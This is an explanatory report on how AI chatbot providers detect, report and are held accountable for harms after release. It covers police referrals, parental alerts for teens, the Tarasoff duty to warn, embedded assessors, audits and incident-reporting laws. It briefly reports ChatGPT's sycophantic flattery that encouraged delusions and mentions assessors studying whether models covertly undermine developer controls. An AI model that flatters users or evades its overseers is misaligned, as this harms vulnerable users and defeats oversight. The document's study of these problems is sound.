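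People also read users' conversations for reasons other than safety. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reports from leaked documents that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that the prompts can contain sensitive personal information. Someone might accept a stranger reading a death threat to protect its target, but object to a stranger reading about their marriage to improve a product. If users can't tell who reads their conversations and why, product review will damage their trust in safety review.

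### Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026, a mass shooting took place in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had flagged the attacker's account for violent content and banned it in June 2025, but had not told the police. After the shooting, OpenAI said the conversations had not shown the credible or imminent planning that it then required for a referral.

*OpenAI Staff Urged Police Referral Months Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (Davis, 2026) reports that some employees wanted to go further and refer the user to the police, but the company's leaders did not do so. As with the sycophantic update of April 2025, the people who noticed the danger did not have the authority to act on it.

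After the shooting, Altman apologised publicly and OpenAI said it had strengthened its referral rules, according to Particle News. According to the April statement, OpenAI still requires an imminent and credible risk, but says its criteria are flexible because a user may not mention the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases.

People can easily judge the original decision too harshly in hindsight. A fair assessment would require knowing how many similar accounts the staff had also wanted to refer, and how many of those users never hurt anyone. A referral also might not have prevented the attack, since the police would still have needed grounds to intervene and might have found nothing.

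The stronger criticism is that OpenAI appears to have had no option between banning a user and calling the police. A ban stops a person from using ChatGPT to plan an attack, but they can still carry it out, and the company can no longer learn from their chats what they are thinking. A ban can also push the person towards a service with weaker safeguards. If OpenAI thought the account was dangerous enough to ban, it had some reason to consider whether anyone else was at risk.

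Requiring a threat to be imminent is a sensible way to avoid needless police visits. But when an attack may be months away, the company has more time for gentler measures, such as a second investigation or a call to a local crisis team. A lack of urgency is therefore a better reason for a milder response than for no response.

### Alerts to parents

For teenagers, OpenAI does have an intermediate step, which is to alert parents who have linked their account to their child's. According to eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*, software flags a worrying exchange and trained staff review it. If they see signs of acute distress, they may notify the parents by email, text or push notification. OpenAI acknowledged that some alerts would be false alarms but thought this better than staying silent.

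In July 2026, OpenAI began telling parents with linked accounts when it banned their teenager for breaking its rules on violence, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*. The company is also working on alerts for accounts it pauses.

#### Common Sense Media's test

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of restrictions and features that it turns on for users aged 13 to 17. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT on teenage accounts shortly before the launch and repeated the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts afterwards, using more than 4,000 prompts in all. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rates the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18 and calls on OpenAI to stop marketing it for now.

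The testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parent accounts, and none of the parent accounts received an alert. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. The institute concludes that alerts seem to depend on a teenager's history rather than on how serious a message is.

The test used too few new accounts to show that such alerts never happen. If each of 13 accounts had a 20% chance of triggering one, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none. But a parent would reasonably expect the chance of an alert to be much higher than 20% after a child writes openly about suicide.

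In OpenAI's defence, it has never promised an alert for every mention of self-harm. Its help pages refer to "limited high-risk situations", and the April statement says alerts are rare. Giving weight to a user's history also helps with the base-rate problem, since a long pattern is better evidence than one message. Trained staff also see a conversation before a parent does, and they may have judged that the testers' messages did not show acute distress.

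This defence is only partly convincing. A teenager who opens an account tonight and describes a plan to die has no history, and an alert three weeks later may be too late. Sending no alert in such a case is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's stated preference for false alarms. Parents who don't know how the system works may take the absence of alerts as a sign that their child is fine.

The institute found other failures that affect children in crisis. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to direct testers to crisis help in more than a quarter of the cases that called for it. It fell below the institute's 95% threshold on three of five severe harms. Some protections worked, including its refusal of explicit sexual roleplay, but others got worse after the launch. The institute repeated its prompts, which makes the comparison fairly careful. But OpenAI may have changed the underlying model at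 the same time, so the new teen settings may not have caused every difference.

Many teenagers may never receive these protections. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, the company automatically moves users into the teen version if its software estimates that they are under 18 or if they state an age between 13 and 17. But the institute found that test accounts registered to adults never switched, even after testers told ChatGPT they were 13 and it acknowledged this.

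The institute takes money from philanthropists and from industry, including companies whose products it evaluates. It says it has full control over its findings, and its severe verdict on OpenAI's chatbot, the most popular one, shows little sign of favouritism towards the company.

#### When a parent is the wrong person to tell

Sending parents more alerts could harm some children. If a girl tells a chatbot that her father hits her, alerting him to her distress could put her in greater danger. A boy who is suicidal because his parents would reject him for being gay might lose the only place where he felt able to talk about it.

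OpenAI does not let parents read their child's conversations, and an alert contains only what they need to support the child. But even a brief alert reveals that the child has said something alarming, and a frightened parent may demand to know what the child said.

Tech Policy Press questions whether teenagers' safety and privacy conflict as much as OpenAI suggests. It accepts that the conflict is partly real, but warns that people have long used child safety to argue for weakening privacy. Some choices could serve both aims. For example, a teenager could name an aunt or school counsellor to receive alerts instead of a parent, and reviewers could check whether the conversation mentioned abuse before contacting anyone at home.

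### A duty to warn

The best-known precedent for requiring someone to break a confidence comes from therapy. In 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told his psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. The psychologist informed the campus police, who briefly detained Poddar but released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her about two months later.

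Her parents sued. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California wrote that confidentiality "ends where the public peril begins". It ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a potential victim if they determine, or by the standards of their profession should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. Depending on the case, this could mean warning the victim, telling the police or doing something else.

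The argument for a similar duty on chatbot providers is that a company may be the only one to know of a threat, and that warning someone is a small burden compared with the loss of a life. A provider that reads conversations to enforce its own rules can hardly call reading them to protect a third party an intolerable intrusion. A potential victim, like Tarasoff, also has no say in the company's privacy policy.

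But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because the court based the duty on the special relationship between therapist and patient. A therapist meets the patient, can ask follow-up questions and has professional standards for assessing danger. A reviewer at OpenAI reads a transcript from a stranger, may not know the person's real name and cannot easily tell a confession from fiction.

Even therapists predict violence poorly. Justice Stanley Mosk accepted the claim in *Tarasoff* because the therapists had allegedly predicted the violence, but he objected to holding therapists liable for violence they merely should have predicted. In 1985, California narrowed therapists' liability to cases where a patient had communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. OpenAI's referral criteria are broader in one respect, because a user doesn't have to name a target.

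A duty modelled on Mosk's view would begin when a trained reviewer concluded that a threat was serious, not when software flagged a user. Companies would then not have to warn people about 80,000 mostly harmless users. The rule would have to specify whose conclusion counts, because OpenAI's staff and leadership reached different conclusions about Tumbler Ridge. It would also have to require companies to make a reasonable effort to look for serious threats, or a company could escape the duty by employing no reviewers.

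### Would people stop confiding?

Justice William Clark, who dissented in *Tarasoff*, thought the ruling would cause more violence than it prevented. If patients knew therapists might report them, some would avoid treatment and others would hide the thoughts they most needed to discuss. The same could happen with chatbots, which many people use because they feel they can't talk to anyone else.

There is some evidence for Clark's fear. In a 2014 article in the *Journal of Law and Economics*, the economist Griffin Edwards estimated the effect of duty-to-warn laws on homicide, using differences in when and how American states adopted them. He concluded that mandatory laws had increased homicides by 5%. Researchers comparing states can mistake other changes for the effect of a law, and talking to a chatbot is not a treatment for violence. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that more reporting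 makes people safer.

Deterrence would probably affect harmless people more than dangerous ones. Someone planning an attack can stop mentioning it or switch to a model that runs on their own computer. But a person who has unwanted violent thoughts and would never act on them may be so terrified of a police visit that they tell nobody. The Reddit user who feared that a chatbot would leak their intrusive thoughts shows how strong such anxiety can be, though that fear was not about the police.

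Sam Altman has argued that conversations with AI should have the same kind of privacy as those with a therapist, and called it "very screwed up" that a lawsuit could force OpenAI to hand them over (Smith, 2025). He was mainly concerned with courts, but *Tarasoff* shows that even a therapist's promise of privacy has limits.

Refusing to report users would not make their conversations fully private. Prosecutors in Tampa quoted a double-murder suspect's ChatGPT conversations in charging documents, including a question about putting a human body in a dumpster, according to Particle News. Gathering evidence after a crime doesn't require anyone to predict the crime, so it produces far fewer false alarms, but it comes too late to protect the victims.

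Telling users plainly what triggers a report could reduce the deterrent effect. "We may contact the police if our staff believe that you are about to seriously hurt someone" is less frightening than a vague statement that the company monitors conversations. The plain statement would also give users a specific commitment to hold the company to.

### Matching the response to the evidence

A company has options between doing nothing and calling the police. It can take a graded approach, using mild measures when the evidence is weak and reserving the most intrusive ones for strong evidence. OpenAI's process already works partly this way. The table outlines a graded approach and shows the harm each response can do when the user poses no threat.

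| Response | Harm if the user is harmless | Evidence needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer more cautiously and suggest sources of help | Some irritation and less useful answers | Weak signs |
| Have a trained person read the conversation | Loss of privacy | A flag that software ranks as serious |
| End the chat or pause the account | Loss of a tool, and perhaps of someone's only outlet | Repeated signs |
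| Tell a contact whom the user chose | Embarrassment | A reviewer's judgement that the user is in acute distress |
| Tell a parent | Conflict at home, or danger if the parent is abusive | The same, plus a check for signs of abuse |
| Tell the police | A frightening and sometimes dangerous visit | A credible threat to someone, after investigation |

The mildest response doesn't require anyone to read the conversation. ChatGPT can now use short safety summaries when warning signs build up across several conversations. OpenAI reports that, in its own tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, the summaries improved safe responses by 52% in cases involving harm to others and 39% in those involving suicide and self-harm. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. A mistaken note that a user had threatened his sister could affect how ChatGPT responded to him later,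 so users need a way to see and correct such notes.

Arithmetic can help set the thresholds. Let *p* be the probability that a user is really dangerous, *B* the expected benefit of acting if so, and *C* the harm of acting if not. Acting does more good than harm if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, that is, if *p* is greater than *C*/(*B* + *C*). Suppose that calling the police about a real planner does 50 times as much good as a needless visit does harm. The call is worthwhile if *p* is above 1 in 51, or about 2%. In the earlier example, a flag from the software alone would not justify a call, because *p* is only 0.9%, but a case that reviewers had passed on would, because *p* is 45%.

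The result depends heavily on *B*, which depends on whether the response works. Police who visit and leave, as they did with Poddar, may achieve very little. If the benefit were 200 times the harm, the threshold would fall to about 0.5%, and under the formula the company should report all 80,720 people the software had flagged. Police could not investigate so many reports properly, and so many visits would frighten millions of other users into silence. The formula includes only the harm to the person reported, so a company that relied on it would call the police too often.

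## How can outsiders check or change a company's decisions?

Outsiders see only part of how a company handles warnings about its users. When Common Sense Media's testers received no parental alerts for new teenage accounts, they couldn't tell whether the software had missed their messages or a reviewer had dismissed them. They also had no way to make OpenAI fix the problem.

How much an outside review can achieve depends on what evidence the reviewers see, how independent they are of the company, how freely they can publish and how much power they have to compel change. Common Sense Media was free to publish and fairly independent, but it had little evidence and no power to compel change. Other arrangements give reviewers more evidence, but usually less independence or freedom to publish. The table shows what is typical.

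| Form of review | Evidence | Independence | Freedom to publish | Power to compel change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tests through ordinary accounts | The chatbot's replies | High, if the funding is separate | Almost complete | Publicity only |
| Audit by invitation | Whatever the contract allows | Weaker if the company chooses and pays the auditor | Set by the contract | Recommendations |
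| Assessors inside the company | Internal models, records and some staff | Limited by the need to keep access | Subject to redaction | Little, unless they report to someone with authority |
| External ethics board | What the company shares | Weaker if the company picks the members | Varies | Usually advice only |
| Reports of flaws by researchers | The chatbot's replies | High | May carry legal risk | Publicity only |
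| Public consultation | Opinions, not records of harm | The company usually designs it | Usually good | The company decides what to adopt |

Outside reviewers mostly need the company's permission to see internal evidence, although an Illinois law will require large developers to have annual independent audits starting in 2028.

### Auditing the company, the model and the product

An audit is a structured examination of a system or company against stated criteria. Jakob Mökander, Jonas Schuett and colleagues (2023) argue in *Auditing large language models* that one kind of audit cannot cover a provider's procedures, its model and everything that deployers build on it. They propose three layers:

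- A governance audit examines the provider, including its procedures, its management of risk and who is accountable for what.
- A model audit tests the model after its initial training but before release, for properties such as robustness and truthfulness.
- An application audit examines a product built on the model, including how it affects people over time.

Application audits are the ones auditors use to detect harm after release. A governance audit of ChatGPT in spring 2025 could have found that testers had no reliable way to raise doubts with the people who approved launches. A model audit could have measured sycophancy, if someone had thought to include it. But only an application audit, which studies people using the product, could have found a user in Allan Brooks's position.

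Auditors at each layer are supposed to use the findings from the others. If an application audit found wrong doses in the pharmacy's app, the model's auditors could test for the same error, and the governance auditors could ask why the provider hadn't warned its customers.

Application audits are easiest when a product has one purpose. For example, auditors can check a pharmacy app's dosing advice against verified doses. ChatGPT has many uses, so auditors must choose which to examine and may choose the wrong ones. Mökander and colleagues also acknowledge that auditors lack agreed measures for ideas such as truthfulness, and that few institutions exist to carry out such audits.

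### A procedure tested on two systems

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) make one of the few proposals for outside review that come with some evidence that they work. They take "assurance" from accounting, where it means examining how an organisation produces its records as well as whether the records are right. For AI, they use it to mean a review that continues throughout a system's life and aims to improve the system rather than punish failures.

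The procedure starts with a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage. The reviewers then interview people ranging from the organisation's leaders to the system's users and the communities it affects. They compare the answers and technical records with a rubric of good practice. Finally, they write a report in a standard format, with recommendations.

The researchers applied the procedure to a tool that tags business documents for a large private firm and to one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experienced practitioners. They report early evidence that the procedure is sound, works in different kinds of organisation and finds problems specific to each system. They found that reviewers need flexibility and that a review's timing matters.

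This is weak evidence for chatbots because each of the two tools does one job for one organisation. The researchers also tested their own procedure, so nobody knows whether other reviewers would reach the same findings. Kim and colleagues do not claim that better processes cause better outcomes, and they say it would take long-term studies to establish that. They count anyone outside the team that builds and runs a system as a third party, which could include another department of the same company.

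Interviews with affected communities would still be useful in chatbot reviews. They might reach people whom a survey of users would miss, such as a man whose sister mentioned his drinking to her chatbot.

### Assessors inside the companies

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began bringing outside assessors into their offices. OpenAI had previously kept tighter control. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offered to pay all its outside assessors, whatever they found, and that it reviewed and approved their publications. Its sample contract treated an unreleased model's outputs, and work based on them, as confidential.

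Outside experts can influence a company's decisions even when the company has the final say. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, outside experts reviewed the company's method for estimating the worst that a malicious user could do with it. OpenAI set the question and made the final choice, but it changed the method and published which suggestions it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest. Other companies could do the same, since a company will find it harder to ignore good advice if it must explain a refusal in public.

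#### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) introduced the first team, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company gave six METR staff equipment and workspace but kept the right to require some redactions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions.

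METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that important evidence was missing, but readers can't check that evidence.

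Anthropic made no redactions to an earlier review, although it had greater rights then. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could have vetoed their whole review. However, they had seen only Anthropic's internal risk report, so they probably had fewer secrets to reveal. Assessors with deeper access may reach better conclusions but be less able to show the public why they are right.

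METR has also partly disagreed with Anthropic in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review appeared on 5 November, nearly four months after the date of those models. A similar delay would be serious for a chatbot update, which can reach millions of people in a day.

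Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. He says that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to AI companies, as METR disclosed, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. He wrote before Anthropic announced the October terms, and METR's freedom to disagree in public addresses part of his criticism. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies give it access to their models and free use of them.

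The objection about authority still holds. A bank supervisor's powers come from the law, so a bank that dislikes the findings can't end the supervision. But METR would lose its best evidence if Anthropic ended their arrangement.

Anthropic also chose the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, which raises a different concern about independence. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't depend on the company they evaluate or hold equity in it. But Accenture helps businesses adopt AI, so it benefits when they trust AI products. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. It acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what such evaluators may see or how they should report.

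#### Four groups at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced assessors from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December, and Transluce accepts no payment. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and the report may not include results about models used only inside OpenAI.

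Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo's statement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the group's right to explain such limits as essential to the pilot.

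*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI also wants time to correct problems before assessors publish them. Delay makes sense if a report would teach people to bypass a safeguard. It is harder to defend if the chatbot is encouraging delusions, because a quick warning would help users and their families, and nobody could do much harm with it.

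Some researchers think the access is too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). The lack of Slack access would have been a serious gap in April 2025, when staff discussed ChatGPT's sycophancy there.

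OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees OpenAI has not approved in advance. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by early December, Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to answer its main questions. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for starting the programme voluntarily, but finds that it falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September.

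The pilots are also short. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a proposal from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

None of these groups can order OpenAI to change a model. But Transluce will give its complete findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee and can take disputes to it. The committee can delay or halt a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions.

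#### Do they look for harm to ordinary users?

OpenAI's first assessments focus on its models "during training and internal use". The table compares how closely each assignment relates to harm that ordinary users might suffer.

| Assessor | Main subject | Harm to ordinary users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Catastrophic risks, including those from AI that speeds up AI research | Not a focus of its published assessments |
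| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly undermine their developers' controls | Indirect |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during a major training run, and the monitors meant to catch it | Indirect |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Partly covered, through manipulation |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside a model during training | Indirect |

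METR's earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had a similar focus. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers AI agents that developers use inside their own companies. Research on manipulation or how training shapes behaviour could eventually help ordinary users, but none of these assignments focuses mainly on emotional dependence, bad medical advice or missed alerts to parents.

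A company could use the same arrangement for those harms. Assessors could measure how long flagged conversations wait for a reviewer, check a random sample of the flags that staff dismissed, and find out whether complaints like Brooks's reach the safety team. They would need strict privacy rules, since they might have to read conversations that users never expected a stranger to see, but much of the work would require only times and outcomes.

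### External ethics boards

An ethics board can consider questions that technical assessors don't, such as whether a company should offer a romantic chatbot at all. Google's attempt to set up such a board lasted little more than a week. On 26 March 2019, Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight outsiders, who were to meet four times that year.

More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member of Google's council, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

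Google had chosen the members itself, so the dispute quickly became about whose values the company wanted to hear. The council could only advise, so its influence would have depended largely on its members' standing, which the dispute had damaged.

In *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier set out the choices a company has to make: the board's responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions and whether they bind the company, and what resources it gets. These choices affect one another. For example, a board with binding powers needs enough staff to understand a case before ruling on it, and members the company can't dismiss for a decision it dislikes.

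Meta's Oversight Board reviews what people may post on the company's social networks. Its decisions about individual posts bind Meta, but its recommendations about general policy are only advice. Meta funds the board through a trust, which makes it harder for the company to punish the board by cutting its budget.

A similar board for a chatbot could hear appeals from people whose accounts the provider has banned, or from parents who received no alert. It would need access to the relevant conversation, and it would rarely hear from third parties.

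Even an advisory board can have some influence if its members are willing to resign. In 2022, most of the ethics board at Axon, the maker of the Taser, voted against a small trial of Taser-armed drones. After a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, the company announced that it would develop such drones anyway. Nine of the board's twelve members resigned, and Axon paused the project. But those members could resign only once, and their departure left Axon with far fewer outside advisers.

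### Reporting flaws from outside

Independent researchers find many problems through ordinary use of a chatbot, but often have nowhere useful to report them. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises a 34-author paper, *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. According to Longpre and Appel, many researchers don't report flaws because they lack legal protection, and others tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several.

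The paper proposes a standard report form and wording that companies can adopt to protect people who test their systems in good faith. It also proposes bounties (payments for reporting flaws) and a central body to pass each report to everyone it concerns. If a researcher found that a model sometimes gave patients instructions to take a weekly medicine every day, the central body could alert the provider and the pharmacies, clinics and insurers that had built products on the model. In the pharmacy example, those warnings depended on one company telling another.

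Similar arrangements have worked for years in software security, but chatbot flaws are often harder to define and repair. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* defines a security vulnerability as a reproducible problem that people widely agree is undesirable and that has a feasible technical fix. It classes most problems with a model's behaviour separately, as "behavioral flaws", including those that may affect users' wellbeing. Sycophancy, for example, has no simple patch, and people may disagree about when warmth becomes flattery.

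Bounties could also steer researchers towards flaws that are easy to demonstrate. One person can show in an afternoon that a chatbot gives instructions for stalking someone, but it would take months to show that it makes lonely people more dependent. A legal promise and a standard form are cheap, so they are worth having despite these limits. But Brooks complained to OpenAI, and it didn't help him. If companies have no duty to investigate and answer complaints, a better form might organise the complaints without making them more effective.

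### What companies choose to publish

Companies can also let outsiders check their decisions by publishing figures regularly. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists the requests it received from governments in the first half of 2026: 620 for user information other than conversation content, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests. In the same period, OpenAI made 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation material, or about 700 a day.

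These figures measure the same harm in the same way every six months, so outsiders can compare one period with the next. But US law already requires companies to report such material once they know about it, so publishing the total is a smaller step than it seems. The page has no comparable figures for users in distress, complaints about harmful advice or flags that reviewers dismissed.

OpenAI has published some information about ChatGPT's risks when under pressure. It explained the April 2025 update after users publicly mocked ChatGPT's flattery. Two months after the Raine family sued, it published an estimate of how many users showed signs of suicidal intent. Both disclosures were valuable, and other companies might have said less. But a company that chooses what to disclose and when can leave out whatever makes it look worst, and outsiders can't easily tell what is missing.

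Disclosure by AI developers isn't clearly improving. For the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers at Stanford and other universities score developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although the researchers had changed some questions and added companies. They found developers especially secretive about how people use their models after release and what effects the models have, the information reviewers of chatbots most need.

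### Guidelines run by scientists

Claudi Bockting, Eva van Dis and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Living guidelines for generative AI* that scientists take charge of oversight. Their article in *Nature* followed two meetings at the University of Amsterdam with representatives of scientific and international organisations. They wanted guidelines based on accountability, transparency and independent oversight, which experts would keep revising because fixed rules would soon be out of date.

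One proposal is for an independent scientific body to audit generative AI systems before release and regularly afterwards. Companies would share details of their models and training data with the auditors. Users would report biased or inaccurate answers through a portal, and the auditors could see the reports and what the company had done about them. The portal would fill a gap, since a person who complains to a provider usually can't find out whether anyone else has reported the same thing.

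In March 2024, the European Commission and European research organisations issued *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research*, which they have since revised. These guidelines are narrower than those the *Nature* article proposed, and it is unclear how much the article influenced them. They advise scientists, universities and funders on using AI in their own work, but do not bind chatbot providers or give anyone the right to inspect those companies.

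No one has created the proposed auditing body. The closest international equivalent may be the scientific panel on AI that the United Nations set up in 2025, whose 40 members assess published research and cannot demand a company's records. The proposal asked companies to disclose valuable secrets to a body with no legal authority over them, and it seems unlikely that they would all have agreed. Scientists could still run the user portal without the companies' cooperation, but they would see only what users chose to submit.

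### Asking the public

Scientists can help establish how a chatbot affects people, but they have no special authority to decide how it should behave. Two companies have asked members of the public how chatbots should behave.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. Anthropic was already training its models to follow a "constitution", a list of principles the company had compiled. The two organizations asked approximately 1,000 American adults, roughly representative in age, sex, income and region, what the principles should be.

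The participants used Polis, a website where people can submit short statements and vote on one another's. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Software grouped people who voted alike. The researchers looked for statements with support across the groups, removed duplicates and irrelevant material, and turned the remaining statements into principles for training.

About half of the public's ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution, but the public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. The researchers then trained two otherwise similar small models, one on each constitution. The models did about equally well on language and mathematics tests, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's version showed less bias in all nine social categories tested, including disability and age.

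The experiment showed that public input could shape a working model without making it less useful, but the experiment had much less effect on Anthropic's product. In March 2024, the company added one principle from the experiment, encouraging respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3. In January 2026, it replaced its list of principles with a long document written mainly by its own staff, with comments from outside experts.

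In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to try out democratic ways of setting rules for AI, and in early 2024 it announced a new team to build on their work. In August 2025, it published the results of an exercise of its own, *Collective alignment*, in which more than 1,000 people from 19 countries compared possible replies to prompts about contested values. OpenAI then checked whether the replies participants preferred were also the ones that best fit its Model Spec.

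The two largely agreed. Where they differed, OpenAI drafted changes to the Model Spec, adopted some, and put off or rejected others. This changed a company's current rules more directly than Anthropic's experiment did, since OpenAI trains its models to follow the Model Spec. But OpenAI wrote the rules, chose the prompts and decided which disagreements justified a change.

Neither exercise gave people evidence about how a released chatbot had affected its users. Participants who see one affectionate reply may reasonably like it, just as users in OpenAI's April 2025 trial preferred the sycophantic version. They might judge the reply differently after learning that heavy users tended to become lonelier. A company could give that evidence to a representative group, including people the chatbot had harmed and people it had helped, and ask whether the chatbot should keep telling users that it would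 miss them. If the company promised beforehand to follow the group's answer, or to explain publicly why it wouldn't, participants would have more influence than they had in either exercise.

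## What does the law require after release?

In the European Union and a few American states, the law now requires some providers to report certain harms to a government. A company can end an assessor's access or reject a public panel's advice, but these reporting duties are binding. The table shows them as they stood in early December 2026.

| Law and status | Covers | Trigger for a report | Deadline | Who sees it | Maximum penalty |
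| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with its code of practice (enforceable since August 2026) | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | A serious incident | 2 to 15 days under the code, with 10 for a death | The EU's AI Office and sometimes national authorities, but not the public | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (little effect before December 2027) | Providers of high-risk systems | A serious incident | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for the most urgent cases | National authorities or the AI Office, but not the public | The same if the AI Office supervises the system, otherwise set by national law |
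| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Developers of frontier models | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | A state office, with an anonymised yearly summary for the public from 2027 | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| New York RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) | Frontier developers with annual revenue over $500 million | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | The state, with no duty to publish the report | $1 million for a first violation |
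| California SB 243 (in force since January 2026) | Operators of companion chatbots | None, because the report is annual | Every year from July 2027 | A state office, which publishes the data | Injured users can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater |
| New York's companion law (in force since November 2025) | Operators of AI companions | No report | None | Nobody | $15,000 a day |

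### What Europe counts as a serious incident

Under the AI Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Dependence on a chatbot counts only if it leads to one of these results.

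The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) suggests how officials may read this definition. Serious harm to health can include a hospital stay, so the case of the woman whose pharmacy app told her to take methotrexate every day would qualify. Serious harm can also include a psychological disease that stops someone from functioning day to day. An incident causes a harm if the harm would probably not have happened without it. Indirect causes count, as when software misreads a scan and a doctor makes the wrong diagnosis as a result.

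The draft sets a much higher threshold for reporting infringements of fundamental rights. Companies would report only those that are significant and large in scale. They would have to report a hiring tool that rejects candidates because of their ethnicity, but not a chatbot that invents a fraud conviction for one job applicant.

The Commission wrote this guidance for high-risk systems and explicitly excluded the separate duty on general-purpose models, so the guidance is only indirect evidence of how the definition applies to ChatGPT or Claude.

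### The duty on general-purpose models

That separate duty comes from Article 55 of the EU AI Act. Providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" must track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold that the models behind the leading chatbots should exceed.

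The duty has existed since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. Three weeks later, it sent providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

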